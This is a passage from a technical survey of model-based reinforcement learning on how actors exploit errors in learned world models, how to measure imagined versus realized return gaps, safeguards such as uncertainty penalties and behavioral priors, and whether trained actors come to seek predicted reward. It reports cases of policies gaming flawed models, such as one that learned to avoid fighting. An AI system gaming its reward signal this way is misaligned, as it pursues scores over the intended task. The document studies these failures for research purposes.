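Fifteen imagined steps cover only a small part of the return. To include the rest, one can run the imagined trajectory for hundreds of steps, or stop early and add the critic's estimate of the remaining return. With a discount of 0.99 and constant rewards, a 500-step rollout leaves out less than 1% of the discounted return, but it uses the model far beyond the length of its training rollouts. A short rollout plus the critic's estimate is closer to what the actor's training maximizes. The two methods can give different results, so it is best to report both.

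The critic can also create a gap even when every prediction is correct. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, its discount factor is 0.997, and a time limit stops each episode after 500 decisions. If the training data does not mark the time limit as an end, a perfect critic predicts a discounted return of 333 at the start of the episode, but the episode's actual discounted return is only 259.

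The opposite mistake is to keep counting rewards after an imagined episode has ended. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) describes a task where episodes last about 10 steps but imagined trajectories run for 15. It reports that in 99.7% of the trajectories the episode ended before the last imagined step, yet a simple score still included later rewards and a final critic value from states the model had never trained on. Weighting each reward by the predicted probability that the episode is still running avoids this.

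### Splitting the gap by source

Three further runs show where a gap comes from. The table uses invented numbers for an actor with an imagined return of 300 and a realized return of 80.

| Rewards added up | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Real rewards on the real trajectory | 80 | |
| Predicted rewards for the same real states | 90 | 10 |
| Predicted rewards when the model replays the recorded actions | 150 | 60 |
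| Predicted rewards when the actor acts freely in the model | 300 | 150 |

The increase of 10 is the reward predictor's error on states that the encoder computed from real observations. The increase of 60 appears when the dynamics network has to predict the states. It includes errors in those states and any strange rewards that the predictor gives to states that never occur in reality. This run still uses the recorded actions, so the actor cannot respond to the model's mistakes. In the last run, the actor can respond to them because it chooses the actions, and the increase of 150 comes from its different choices. If the imagined return ends with a critic estimate, comparing that estimate with a longer imagined rollout gives a fourth part of the gap.

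The split between replay and free action is harder to interpret in a random environment. Suppose a robot leans left because a gust of wind pushed it right. If the model replays the lean but samples a different gust, the imagined robot may fall, even if the model is perfect. The replay return is then too low, which makes the increase from replay to free action too large by the same amount. In that case, only the sum of the two increases is informative.

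A small error on real states is only weak evidence that the rest of the gap is small. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on a running task. The reward-prediction error was small and nearly the same for all five, but models with larger errors in predicted motion had lower real returns. The largest model had nearly the best reward predictions and the worst motion predictions, and its return collapsed. These were five related models on one task, so the pattern is only suggestive.

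Replay also tests only the actions that the actor took. Vakalis made the same small changes to the actions in a simulator and in three world models trained on video, then compared the effects on a running robot's speed five steps later. The models' predictions of these effects were worse than predicting no effect, although the overall change in their latent features pointed in roughly the right direction. Five models of another design made less severe errors. For an actor that learns by comparing actions, errors in predicting the effects of changed actions matter more than errors on a recorded sequence.

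### Gaps without exploitation

A gap means that the predictions are wrong for a policy, but the cause may be unrelated to what the actor learned. For example, a reward predictor that is 0.1 too high at every step gives every policy a gap of 10 at a discount of 0.99. This error is harmless if all episodes have the same length.

Partial observation can also produce a gap. Suppose a reward of 100 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the camera cannot show which. The best possible prediction for opening the left door is 50. The gap is then 50 in episodes where the reward is behind the right door and −50 in episodes where it is behind the left. These gaps cancel out over a fair sample of start states, but not if the experimenter examines only the failures.

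A hidden property can also change after training. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) tested a trained DreamerV3 agent on a simulated walker while lowering the friction of the ground. The paper reports that the real reward fell from about 650 to about 200, but the imagined movements did not reflect the change, even though the model first received five observations from the slippery environment. The actor could not have learned to exploit this error, because its training ended before the friction changed.

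An outdated critic can shift the gap in either direction. If an actor's realized return has just risen from 100 to 150 and the critic still predicts 120, the gap is −30. If the actor has just become worse, the same delay produces an overestimate.

### Comparing with a reference policy

One can separate these cases from exploitation by also measuring a reference policy in the same model, such as an earlier version of the actor or a policy that imitates the recorded data. The numbers in this table are also invented.

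| Policy | Imagined return | Realized return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Actor A | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Actor B | 300 | 80 | 220 |

The model greatly overestimates actor A's return, but A is still better than the reference policy. Training gained 60 of the 200 points the model predicted. Actor B has the same imagined return but is worse than the reference, so the model ranks B and the reference in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as this kind of misranking.

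The imagined gain over the reference is the real gain plus the difference between the actor's gap and the reference's gap. For actor A this is 200 = 60 + 140, and for actor B it is 200 = −10 + 210. A bias that affects both policies equally cancels out. An actor can have a small gap and still be ranked incorrectly. If the model predicted 85 for actor B and 60 for the reference, B's gap would be only 5, but the model would still wrongly rank B above the reference.

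The real difference between actor B and the reference is only 10 points. If returns have a standard deviation of 50, a difference of that size reaches twice its standard error after about 200 episodes of each policy.

Few published results include all four numbers. For instance, Ha and Schmidhuber report a Doom score for random actions in the real game but not in the model.

### Measurements in Dreamer agents

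Whether an agent collects its own data makes a large difference to the gap. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, trained DreamerV3 on 31 tasks in three ways. One agent collected its own data as usual. A second learned only from the first agent's complete records. A third received the same training batches as the first, in the same order, so it differed from the first only in its initial weights. To measure the gap, they subtracted the discounted reward of a real trajectory from the critic's estimate at its start.

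In the four tasks examined most closely, the two agents that collected no data overestimated their returns far more throughout training. They had learned from the same data, but it did not show the results of their own mistakes. In a maze, one of them ended up in an unfamiliar area while its world model reconstructed an image showing the agent close to the goal.

The world model was not the only cause, because these agents still performed worse, to varying degrees, when Chen and colleagues gave them the same world model as the agent that collected data. Overestimation did not always do harm. On a task with a running four-legged robot, the agent with the complete records seemed less affected by its inflated values.

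Chen and colleagues also question their own measure. On a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, the critic's error was larger than the true return, even for the agent that collected its own data. Critics learn partly from their own estimates and may never match real returns exactly. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing average predicted rewards with real ones instead.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared imagined and realized rewards for Dreamer agents with Gaussian or categorical latent states, trained five times on each of four control tasks. From each of 1,000 start states per run, the actor imagined 50 steps, and the simulator then executed the same actions. The predicted rewards were systematically too high, but they were accurate when the model received a new observation before each one-step prediction. The overestimates therefore came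 mainly from long imagined trajectories, not from the reward predictor's errors on familiar states.

Berger and colleagues' explanation is that imagined trajectories drift toward familiar regions of the latent space, regardless of what would happen in reality. A trained agent's records contain many successful movements, so a stumbling robot may recover in imagination when the real one would fall. This bias can arise without the actor searching for errors in the model, but the actor may learn from it that stumbling is harmless. The evidence for the drift is partly visual, and they present it as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

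The measurement may also exaggerate the gap between the policy's imagined and realized returns, because the simulator executed the imagined actions unchanged. The actor would have reacted to the real states and might have earned more.

Spieler and Behnke measured the small gap for Dream-MPC combined with Dreamer on a single task, the acrobot, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run. The prediction horizon was only 15 steps, and they note that models of other environments might be less accurate. The agent averaged only 147 out of 1,000 on this task, with large differences between runs, so a large overestimate was possible only if the model predicted success that did not occur. Without a reference policy, the result also does not show whether the model ranked policies correctly.

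### A policy that stopped fighting

In the most detailed recent case of exploitation, Kieto (2026, *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*) trained a policy for a game in which two teams of five heroes fight along three lanes, destroy towers and try to reach the enemy's base. There are 206 units, and a game can last 6,000 time steps. The policy controls one whole team and plays against a trained network that comes with the game.

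The policy trained only inside a learned world model, in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, whereas Dreamer agents typically imagine about 15 steps. Kieto used PPO, which relies on returns and does not differentiate through the model. Some rules, such as when new units appear, were written by hand, while the model learned movement, damage, deaths and the fall of towers.

With short episodes and the game's own reward, the policy won no real games. Longer episodes, a reward for winning and more computing power raised its win rate to 5.7% as radiant, one of the game's two sides. The largest improvement, to 33.7%, came after Kieto halved the reward for experience points, which the model overestimated, and added rewards for attacking towers.

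The next step was a loop of four simultaneous processes. One played the newest policy in the real game and recorded the results. Another retrained the world model, taking a quarter of each batch from the policy's hundred most recent games. A third trained the policy in the updated model, and the fourth tested each new policy in 60 real games per side. The best policy from the loop's first run won 53% of its games on the Radiant side.

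But in two runs, with learning rates that differed by a factor of six, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins out of 60 and then collapsed to between zero and eight within four to six updates. The two runs needed nine resets in total. Retraining the model on the policy's own games was therefore not enough to stop the policy from exploiting it.

The table shows how strongly several quantities correlated with real wins during the collapse in the slower run.

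| Quantity | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|
| Reward in the model | 0.23 |
| Experience points in the model | 0.29 |
| Deaths in the model | 0.16 |
| Randomness of the policy | −0.37 |
| Kills in real games | 0.84 |
| Deaths in real games | 0.82 |

The policy was learning to stop fighting, so real kills and deaths fell together and games ran to the time limit. The training reward penalized deaths, and the model predicted too much reward for gathering experience in safety, so avoiding fights scored well in imagination. Training had made the policy worse than its earlier version, while the imagined results suggested steady progress. Kieto concludes that exploitation is invisible from inside the model. More precisely, none of the quantities recorded there revealed it in this run, though another might have.

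To find the model's errors, Kieto built a debugging tool that starts the real game and the model from the same state and feeds the recorded actions of all ten heroes to both. This is the replay step from the decomposition above. The tool shows both versions side by side, marks each unit's true position, and lists differences in health, position or the timing of abilities. It also counts events such as deaths and falling towers over hundreds of replays, and compares the model's errors with the errors from predicting that nothing changes.

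The tool showed that the model's accuracy depended on who was playing. Before the loop, the model predicted the right number of falling towers in its original training games but 1.79 times the real number in the final policy's games. In the final policy's games, its predictions of hero and tower health after 200 steps were also worse than predicting no change. The model from the continuous loop reduced the ratio to 1.16 and the error in hero positions from 22.8 to 9.7 map cells.

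Kieto measured the effect of this repair by freezing the old and repaired models and training the same starting policy twice in each. The policies trained in the old model won 49.0% of real radiant games, and those trained in the repaired model won 58.2%. The starting policy had won 53%, so training in the old model probably didn't help and may have made the policy worse.

A penalty for moving away from an anchor policy, the one with the best real results so far, stopped the collapse. A new policy replaced the anchor only if it won at least nine more radiant games out of 300 on fresh starting conditions. In a separate test with one run per variant, removing the penalty for deaths delayed the collapse by about ten updates, while anchoring to the starting policy prevented it. With both changes, the full loop needed no resets and replaced its anchor four times in 69 updates.

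The final policy won 421 of 600 radiant games (70.2%), none of which Kieto had used to choose between policies. Reserving games for this test mattered because an earlier policy had won 45% of the games used for selection but only 34% of the reserved ones.

On the other side, called dire, the policy won no games, but neither did the game's own network when it played against itself. As radiant, that network won every game in less than half the time. The policy won mostly by spreading out and wearing down towers. It rarely used stuns before kills, and the model reproduced almost none of the real stuns. Kieto suggests that the policy can only learn the parts of the game that the model represents well. But the policy already played this way before the loop, and no experiment has yet improved the model's stuns to see whether the policy starts using them.

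The results come from single runs against one opponent and took about 46,000 real games, most of them used to choose between policies. They show that tests in real games can keep such a policy on course, but not that a small number of games would be enough.

### Whether disagreement predicts the gap

A warning signal that is easier to obtain would make many of these real tests unnecessary. The usual candidate is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained to make the same prediction. The networks should disagree more where data is scarce. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) argues that such uncertainty is a good indicator of errors in the dynamics, provided that the model has enough capacity to represent the environment. In a small maze, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found high uncertainty where their model made wrong predictions.

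Disagreement among an ensemble's predictions can rank errors well but still be a poor estimate of their size. Singh (2026) tested a published world model of a four-legged robot that has an ensemble of five predictors in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. If disagreement had also matched the size of the errors, about 68% of errors would have been smaller than one standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, but only 4.6% were. One reason is that the model feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member at each step, so their differences cannot accumulate. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%.

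Disagreement can also fail to rank errors when the actions are unusual. In one family of five models, Vakalis found a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error for actions like those of a trained policy, but only 0.03 for random actions. This matters because a warning would be most useful when an actor is drifting into unfamiliar behavior.

The evidence that disagreement indicates error is even weaker for Dreamer's type of world model. Berger and colleagues started imagined trajectories from unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's. The networks' disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the position errors kept growing. This fits their account of the drift, since the networks agree in familiar regions even if the robot is actually elsewhere. Singh's model predicts the robot's physical measurements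 directly, which may be why disagreement ranked its errors so much better over long rollouts.

These studies compared disagreement with errors in predicted states or features, and many such errors do not affect the reward. None tested whether disagreement predicts the gap between imagined and realized returns. Disagreement between dynamics networks also cannot reveal when a reward predictor or critic gives too high an estimate for a correctly predicted state.

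## What limits exploitation during training

Most safeguards against exploitation either correct the world model and critic on the states and actions the actor reaches, or keep the actor to states and actions where both are already accurate. The table lists the main safeguards. Researchers have tested only some of them with ablations, and the case for the others rests mainly on plausible reasoning.

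| Safeguard | Error it limits | Main cost | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data from the current actor | Errors in places the actor has begun to visit | Real trials | Yes, on 31 tasks |
| Short imagined trajectories from recorded states | Drift of the imagined states | More reliance on the critic | Yes, with conflicting results |
| Real rewards in the critic's training | Reward errors that reach the critic | Rewards come from outdated behavior | Not among DreamerV3's main ablations |
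| Penalty for uncertain predictions | Overestimates in unfamiliar regions | Loses good but unfamiliar actions | Yes, with mixed results |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | Unfamiliar actions | Less room to improve | Single runs in one game |
| Dynamics trained on unselected recordings | Overoptimistic predictions | Fewer examples of rare successes | None for Dreamer 4 |

### Data from the actor's own behavior

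An agent that keeps acting in the real environment records the results of its actor's mistakes and trains its world model and critic on them. Because training pushes the actor toward states that the world model and critic overrate, the new data tends to cover the states where they need correction.

Chen and colleagues removed this correction from DreamerV3 by training agents on data that another agent had collected. In a maze, the agent that collected its own data reached the goal, and the two that collected none did not. Those two had learned to go where the data was sparse. The typical place on their final routes appeared 54.5 and 37 times in the data, compared with 650 times for the agent that collected its own.

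A small amount of new data restored most of the lost performance. An agent trained on fixed data matched the original agent when it could also collect its own data, guided by the world model's prediction error, in real steps equal to 6% of the fixed data set. Recordings of exploration also helped, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough, presumably because they rarely show what happens after a mistake.

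On real robots, new recordings take time and supervision, so some researchers update the model only rarely. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers inside a learned video model. They fitted the model to 1,500 trajectories from the initial controller, improved the controller in imagination, and refined the model with 1,000 trajectories from the improved controller. They also started some imagined trajectories near states where the current controller had failed, so the model did not have to predict all the steps leading up to those states.

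On simulated manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that used the same number of real trajectories, but never updated its model afterward, reached 50.9%. The two methods also used different video models, so this comparison does not show how much the update contributed.

New data does not guarantee stable training. In Kieto's ten-hero game, the policy collapsed repeatedly even though the model kept training on the latest games. New data corrects a model error only after the actor has begun to exploit it, and the actor may find another error before the model is corrected.

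### Short trajectories from recorded states

DreamerV3 starts each imagined trajectory from a recorded state and stops after about 15 steps, which limits how far the imagined states can drift. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Lee, 2026) describes the same precaution in MBPO, a 2019 agent that used short rollouts branching from real experience.

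Shortening the imagined trajectory makes the return depend more on the critic. In a plain return over H imagined steps, the critic's estimate has a weight of γᴴ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 250. So if the critic overrates states outside the data, nearly all of that error enters the return of a short trajectory.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found that stopping imagined trajectories early can do more harm than drift. Their agent, NEUBAY, learns from fixed recordings with an ensemble of 100 dynamics networks. Each imagined trajectory continues until the networks disagree by more than a threshold. When the threshold was the highest disagreement on any recorded step, many trajectories ran for hundreds of steps, and the agent averaged 80.1 on 12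 data sets of simulated walking and running, where 100 is about expert level. When the threshold was low enough that a tenth of the recorded steps exceeded it, the average fell to 22.5, and the critic's estimates rose far above the real returns.

Amos and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results from SAC-SVG(H) with two to four imagined steps. The two findings are compatible because the methods differ. Unlike SAC-SVG(H), NEUBAY does not backpropagate through its model, so its long trajectories create no long products of slopes. SAC-SVG(H) also collects new data, which can correct its critic. NEUBAY's dynamics networks normalize their internal features, which limits how far a prediction can move in one step. Without this normalization, the predicted states on a running task began to grow out of control after about 10 steps.

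### A separate stopping point for each trajectory

A fixed horizon treats all imagined trajectories alike, although some go wrong sooner than others. Gupta and Lee's method chooses when to hand over to the critic separately for each one. They added a gate g, between 0 and 1, to DreamerV3's lambda-return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λgₜ₊₁)vₜ₊₁ + λgₜ₊₁Gₜ₊₁]

At g = 1 this is the usual lambda-return, and at g = 0 the critic's value replaces everything after the next state. States after a closed gate also get no weight in the actor's and critic's losses.

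Two extra networks control the gate. One predicts how the latent state changes in one step, and the other learns to remove noise from recorded latent states, which indicates where those states are dense. Their combined output gives each latent state a direction of movement. Neighboring states would spread out where their directions diverge. The agent adds up this spreading along the trajectory and closes the gate, abruptly or gradually, once the total passes a threshold.

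The table gives average scores over ten runs near the end of training.

| Task | DreamerV3 | Abrupt gate | Gradual gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 946 | 944 | 951 |
| Walker, running | 667 | 744 | 723 |
| Cheetah, running | 653 | 790 | 816 |
| Finger, turning an object | 823 | 924 | 825 |
| Atari Pong | 20.0 | 20.5 | 20.8 |

The gate accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding the two networks without using their signal already beat plain DreamerV3 on the cheetah task and roughly matched the abrupt gate on the running walker. Gupta and Lee suggest that shared optimization details, such as gradient clipping, may be responsible. On the cheetah task, a fixed handover after six steps did worse than the abrupt gate. This supports choosing the handover point separately for each trajectory, but Gupta and Lee did not try every fixed horizon.

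Even the gate's own contribution might have little to do with exploitation. On the control tasks, this version of DreamerV3 trains its actor by backpropagation through the model, so an earlier handover also shortens the chain of derivatives. Gupta and Lee did not test whether the signal tracks prediction errors, and they warn against treating it as a calibrated measure of uncertainty. The signal also starts from zero on every trajectory, so a trajectory that begins in an unfamiliar region initially looks as safe as any other. The method adds 2–7% to the running time and does not reduce the number of imagined steps, because the agent generates the full trajectory before applying the gate.

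### Real rewards for the critic

Another safeguard acts on the critic directly. DreamerV3 trains its critic on imagined trajectories with a weight of 1 and on recorded trajectories with a weight of 0.3. While an episode continues, the target for a recorded step is

Gₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)Rₜ₊₁ + λGₜ₊₁]

where rₜ is the real reward and Rₜ₊₁ is the imagined return from the next recorded state. Hafner and colleagues introduced this loss to improve value predictions where rewards are hard to predict. The reward predictor's errors cannot affect rₜ, though they can still enter through R.

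The real rewards in this target come from actions that earlier actors took, while R estimates what the current actor would earn. The target therefore switches to the imagined return after about 20 real rewards on average if λ is 0.95. If every imagined return along a long recording is too high by 100 and the discount is 0.997, the target is still too high by about 94. The imagined trajectories have more than three times the weight and train the critic toward the full error.

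The loss also cannot correct a state that appears only in imagination, because no recording contains that state. Hafner and colleagues do not mention the loss when discussing their ablation experiments on 14 tasks, so those results do not show how much it helps.

### Penalties when no new data arrives

An agent that learns from a fixed data set cannot test its actor's new behavior in the real environment. An error in the world model or critic that one real episode would expose can last throughout training, and every update may move the actor further toward exploiting it. The imagined return keeps rising as this happens, so it does not show when to stop training.

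Many published offline agents get some help from the real environment. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each data set by testing the final policies in the real environment, which they describe as common practice. A robot that must work on its first real attempt could not be tuned this way.

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the imagined reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form, written here with c for the strength of the penalty:

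penalized reward = r(s, a) − c·u(s, a)

The uncertainty u is typically the disagreement within an ensemble. With c = 2, a familiar action with a predicted reward of 5 and a disagreement of 0.1 scores 4.8, while an unfamiliar action with a predicted reward of 8 and a disagreement of 2 scores 4. MOPO introduced a penalty of this kind in 2020. MOReL, from the same year, instead sends unknown transitions to a penalized state that the imagined agent cannot leave.

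In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) applied such a penalty to a simulated four-legged robot. Without it, the policy earned a higher imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. Increasing the penalty reduced the gap between imagined and simulated return, but it also reduced the imagined reward. A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, because the model may perfectly predict the low return of a robot that stands still.

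Ni and colleagues tested the penalty's effect on real scores by adding it to NEUBAY at several strengths.

| Data sets | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Ant in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, the penalty helped little or not at all, and strong penalties clearly hurt performance. But the effect varied widely, and on one data set with a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY kept its uncertainty threshold for ending trajectories in all these tests, so they don't show that an agent can ignore uncertainty altogether.

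Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback of pessimism with a choice between two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A strong enough penalty makes the agent choose that machine forever, even if the other one pays out more often. NEUBAY's actor remembers earlier outcomes, so it can learn to try the unknown machine briefly and then settle on the better one. If the unknown machine is worse, the agent loses a little reward by trying it.

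Pessimistic agents still lead this comparison, but MOPO itself has fallen behind. It averages 70.3 on the 12 D4RL data sets, while VIPO, its best pessimistic successor in the comparison, averages 83.6 and NEUBAY averages 80.1.

A penalty can succeed even if model errors weren't the problem. Sims and colleagues concluded that penalties had mainly been keeping actors away from states where the critic's values were untrained. Penalties face another difficulty in Dreamer's latent models, where Berger and colleagues found that disagreement could fade while errors kept growing.

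*HaWMPO* (2026) estimates how reliable each imagined robot trajectory is by training a separate network rather than relying on disagreement, and gives unreliable trajectories less influence on the policy. The method beat its baselines on simulated tasks, but the network learns from hand-designed signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, and may miss others.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded human play

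Dreamer 4 had to learn Minecraft from 2,541 hours of human play, a tenth of which Hafner and colleagues set aside for evaluation. To limit exploitation, it restricts what imagination training can change, and it uses no uncertainty penalty.

A large transformer predicts the game's future, and smaller networks attached to it output actions, rewards and values. Because the actor shares the transformer with the world model, an update to improve the actor could also distort the predictions. Hafner and colleagues therefore freeze the transformer and the reward predictor while the actor and critic train. The actor can then use only the information the transformer already extracts. Training the transformer too requires keeping the original prediction losses to preserve the world model.

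The dynamics also receive no information about the current task. Otherwise the model could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to mine diamonds, whatever the actor does.

Success is rare in the recordings, so half of the training sequences are chosen to show the player accomplishing a task. The other half are a uniform sample. The actor learns to imitate people from the successful half, while the dynamics model is trained only on the uniform half, "to avoid optimistic generations". Suppose that an attempt succeeds by luck 10% of the time. If the dynamics model were trained on both halves, 55% of the attempts in its data would succeed, and it would learn to predict success far too often. Uniform sampling does, however, give the model fewer examples of rare events such as finding a diamond. Hafner and colleagues describe no similar restriction for the reward predictor.

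Dreamer 4 also restricts the actor directly with the behavioral prior, a frozen copy of the policy that imitates people. Alongside the PMPO loss, the actor minimizes

0.3 × Σₐ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π_prior(a|s)]

If people press a button 1% of the time in some situation, an actor that always presses it receives a penalty of 0.3 × ln 100, or about 1.4. Raising the probability of a common action from 30% to 60% adds a penalty of only about 0.06. The actor can therefore shift easily among things that people do but is penalized heavily for things they almost never do. The penalty also discourages good strategies that no player showed. Because it applies to single actions, a long series of ordinary actions could still lead the actor somewhere unfamiliar.

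Hafner and colleagues ran the agent for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. The table compares the agent before and after imagination training.

| Item obtained | Before imagination training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Furnace | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
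| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The agent also became faster, making the iron pickaxe after an average of 13.3 minutes in successful episodes instead of 17.0. The improvement in iron pickaxes is far too large to be chance. The diamonds are weaker evidence, because 0.7% is only seven episodes. If both versions were equally good at finding diamonds, all seven would come from the same version about once in 64 comparisons.

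Imagination training therefore improved real behavior even though the actor had never tested that behavior in the game. A person playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 set tasks, but inventory items sometimes changed over time, an error that an actor could exploit when crafting tools. Hafner and colleagues do not report how much return the model predicted, so it is unclear how often the actor exploited this error.

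Hafner and colleagues also report no version of Dreamer 4 without the behavioral prior, or with dynamics trained on the successful sequences. Both restrictions address real dangers, but how much they contributed to the result is unknown. The closest evidence for the prior comes from Kieto's single runs, in which a similar penalty kept the policy from collapsing. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective data from the real game in future, which would restore some of the correction that Dreamer 4 lacks.

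### Repairing the model with preferences

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose correcting a world model without new real trials. A person looks at two imagined sequences and chooses the more realistic one. Let ℓ be the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to a sequence's transitions. The model is then trained as if the chance of preferring sequence A to sequence B were

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(ℓ_B − ℓ_A))

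so each answer makes the transitions in the preferred sequence more probable relative to those in the other. A comparison carries little information about a whole model. In small puzzle environments, learning the dynamics from scratch took about a million comparisons to reach an accuracy similar to that from 1,000 recorded transitions.

RENEW reduces this burden by starting more of the sequences in states where an ensemble's predictions differ. The table shows the percentage of transitions that models of simple mazes predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 comparisons.

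| Maze size | Before | Uniform choice of start states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons with uniformly chosen start states made the original model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced the model's error by about a third. The uniform method may have overwritten correct predictions while training on inaccurate imagined sequences.

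A program that knew the true transitions made these comparisons, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with people's less consistent answers. The experiments also measure the model's errors and uncertainty, not the return of an actor trained in the repaired model. Even at 97.2% accuracy, a maze model may contain a gap in a wall that an actor could exploit.

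## Whether the actor comes to seek predicted reward

Training an actor for high predicted reward does not necessarily make predicted reward its goal. Once trained, Dreamer's actor maps a latent state to an action without using the reward predictor or the critic, and nothing in its design requires it to represent reward.

When we say that an actor pursues something, we are predicting what it will do when circumstances change. For example, if a chair blocks a robot's usual path to a shelf, a robot that pursues the goal of putting a cup on the shelf will find another way around, while one that has only learned a sequence of movements will run into the chair.

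### Three hypotheses that predict the same behavior

Suppose that a robot earns a reward for every step that a cup stands on a shelf. All the cups in its recordings are red, and the reward predictor has learned to give a high reward for anything red at shelf height. The agent trains an actor with this predictor, and the robot reliably puts the red cup on the shelf. There are three possible accounts of what the actor has learned:

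- **Learned responses.** The actor is a bundle of rules such as "if the gripper is above the cup, close it", and represents no goal.
- **Outcome-seeking.** The actor represents where the cup is and chooses actions that bring it to the shelf.
- **Score-seeking.** The actor represents what the reward predictor scores highly, which is red at shelf height, and chooses actions that bring this about with or without a cup.

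A real actor could be a mixture, for example with fixed responses for grasping and a represented goal for moving around the room.

As long as cups are the only red things that reach the shelf, the predictor is accurate and the three actors behave identically. They also earn the same imagined return, because it depends on the actions an actor takes and not on how it computes them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly describes how a system that seeks reward over a whole episode and one that seeks the return on a single action can behave alike in typical cases.

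Training in imagination can break the tie between score-seeking and outcome-seeking. If some imagined trajectories contain a red book close to the shelf, an actor that shelves the book gets the full predicted reward sooner than an actor that goes to fetch the cup. Training therefore favors score-seeking wherever the two differ in imagination. But it equally favors a simple response such as "if a red book is near, put it on the shelf", so an actor that exploits errors in its predictor is not necessarily score-seeking. For example, the controller that Ha and Schmidhuber trained on Doom exploited its model, but it was a single linear layer with little capacity to represent goals.

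### The argument over reward as a target

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that trained agents will probably not have reward as their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and early in training those mostly concern the task. Selecting for reward also selects equally for whatever accompanies it, such as reaching the goal. A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE. DreamerV3 is a borderline case because it updates its actor with REINFORCE but gets the returns from a learned model. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions for their expected reward will tend to earn more than trying to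 complete the task, so gradient descent should favor it over time. He added that learning to value the task instead would require reward to match the task perfectly in practice. Rewards from a predictor with errors do not meet that condition. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, answered that an agent might come to value the task while reward still matches it, and then deliberately avoid exploring cases where the two differ. This answer is weaker for Dreamer, because its entropy bonus keeps the actor trying other actions in imagination, where mistakes have no real consequences.

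### Changing the reward after training

One possible test is to replace the reward predictor after training. PlaNet scores every plan with its predictor and has no critic, so its next plan would reflect the new rewards. A frozen Dreamer actor would not change. We know this without an experiment because the actor's action depends only on the latent state. All three hypotheses predict this result, so the test cannot separate them. It does show that a score-seeking actor could only pursue what the old predictor scored highly, since the new one doesn't affect its actions.

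Planners that use a critic fall in between. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, so most of its estimated return can come from its critic. Such a planner could keep heading for the old goal until its critic learns the new rewards.

If the agent retrains its actor and critic with the new predictor, the actor's behavior changes under all three hypotheses. Testing how the change spreads could be more informative. An experimenter could retrain the actor only from starting points in one half of a room, then test it in the other half. If the actor represents a goal, changing that goal should affect its behavior everywhere, whereas separate responses would have to change one by one. The evidence would still be indirect, because responses that rely on the same features can also change together.

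In related work on agents that keep learning, *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a measure of how well an agent adapts when the reward changes in one part of the environment. On a simple task where a car has to climb a hill, MuZero adapted much better than a standard model-free method but fell well short of ideal model-based behavior.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) adapted the test for PlaNet and DreamerV2. The agent controls a simulated arm using camera images and can reach either of two targets. After the agent has learned the task, the reward at one target changes, and the agent gets new experience only from the area around that target. To do well elsewhere, it has to combine the new reward with what it learned earlier about the rest of the environment.

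In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted only when their replay buffers discarded outdated rewards close to the new experience. Both agents learn from whole sequences, so the buffers keep the sequences and the reward predictor skips steps with missing rewards. With this change, DreamerV2's predictor learned the new reward of about 1 at the altered target, and both agents came close to optimal performance.

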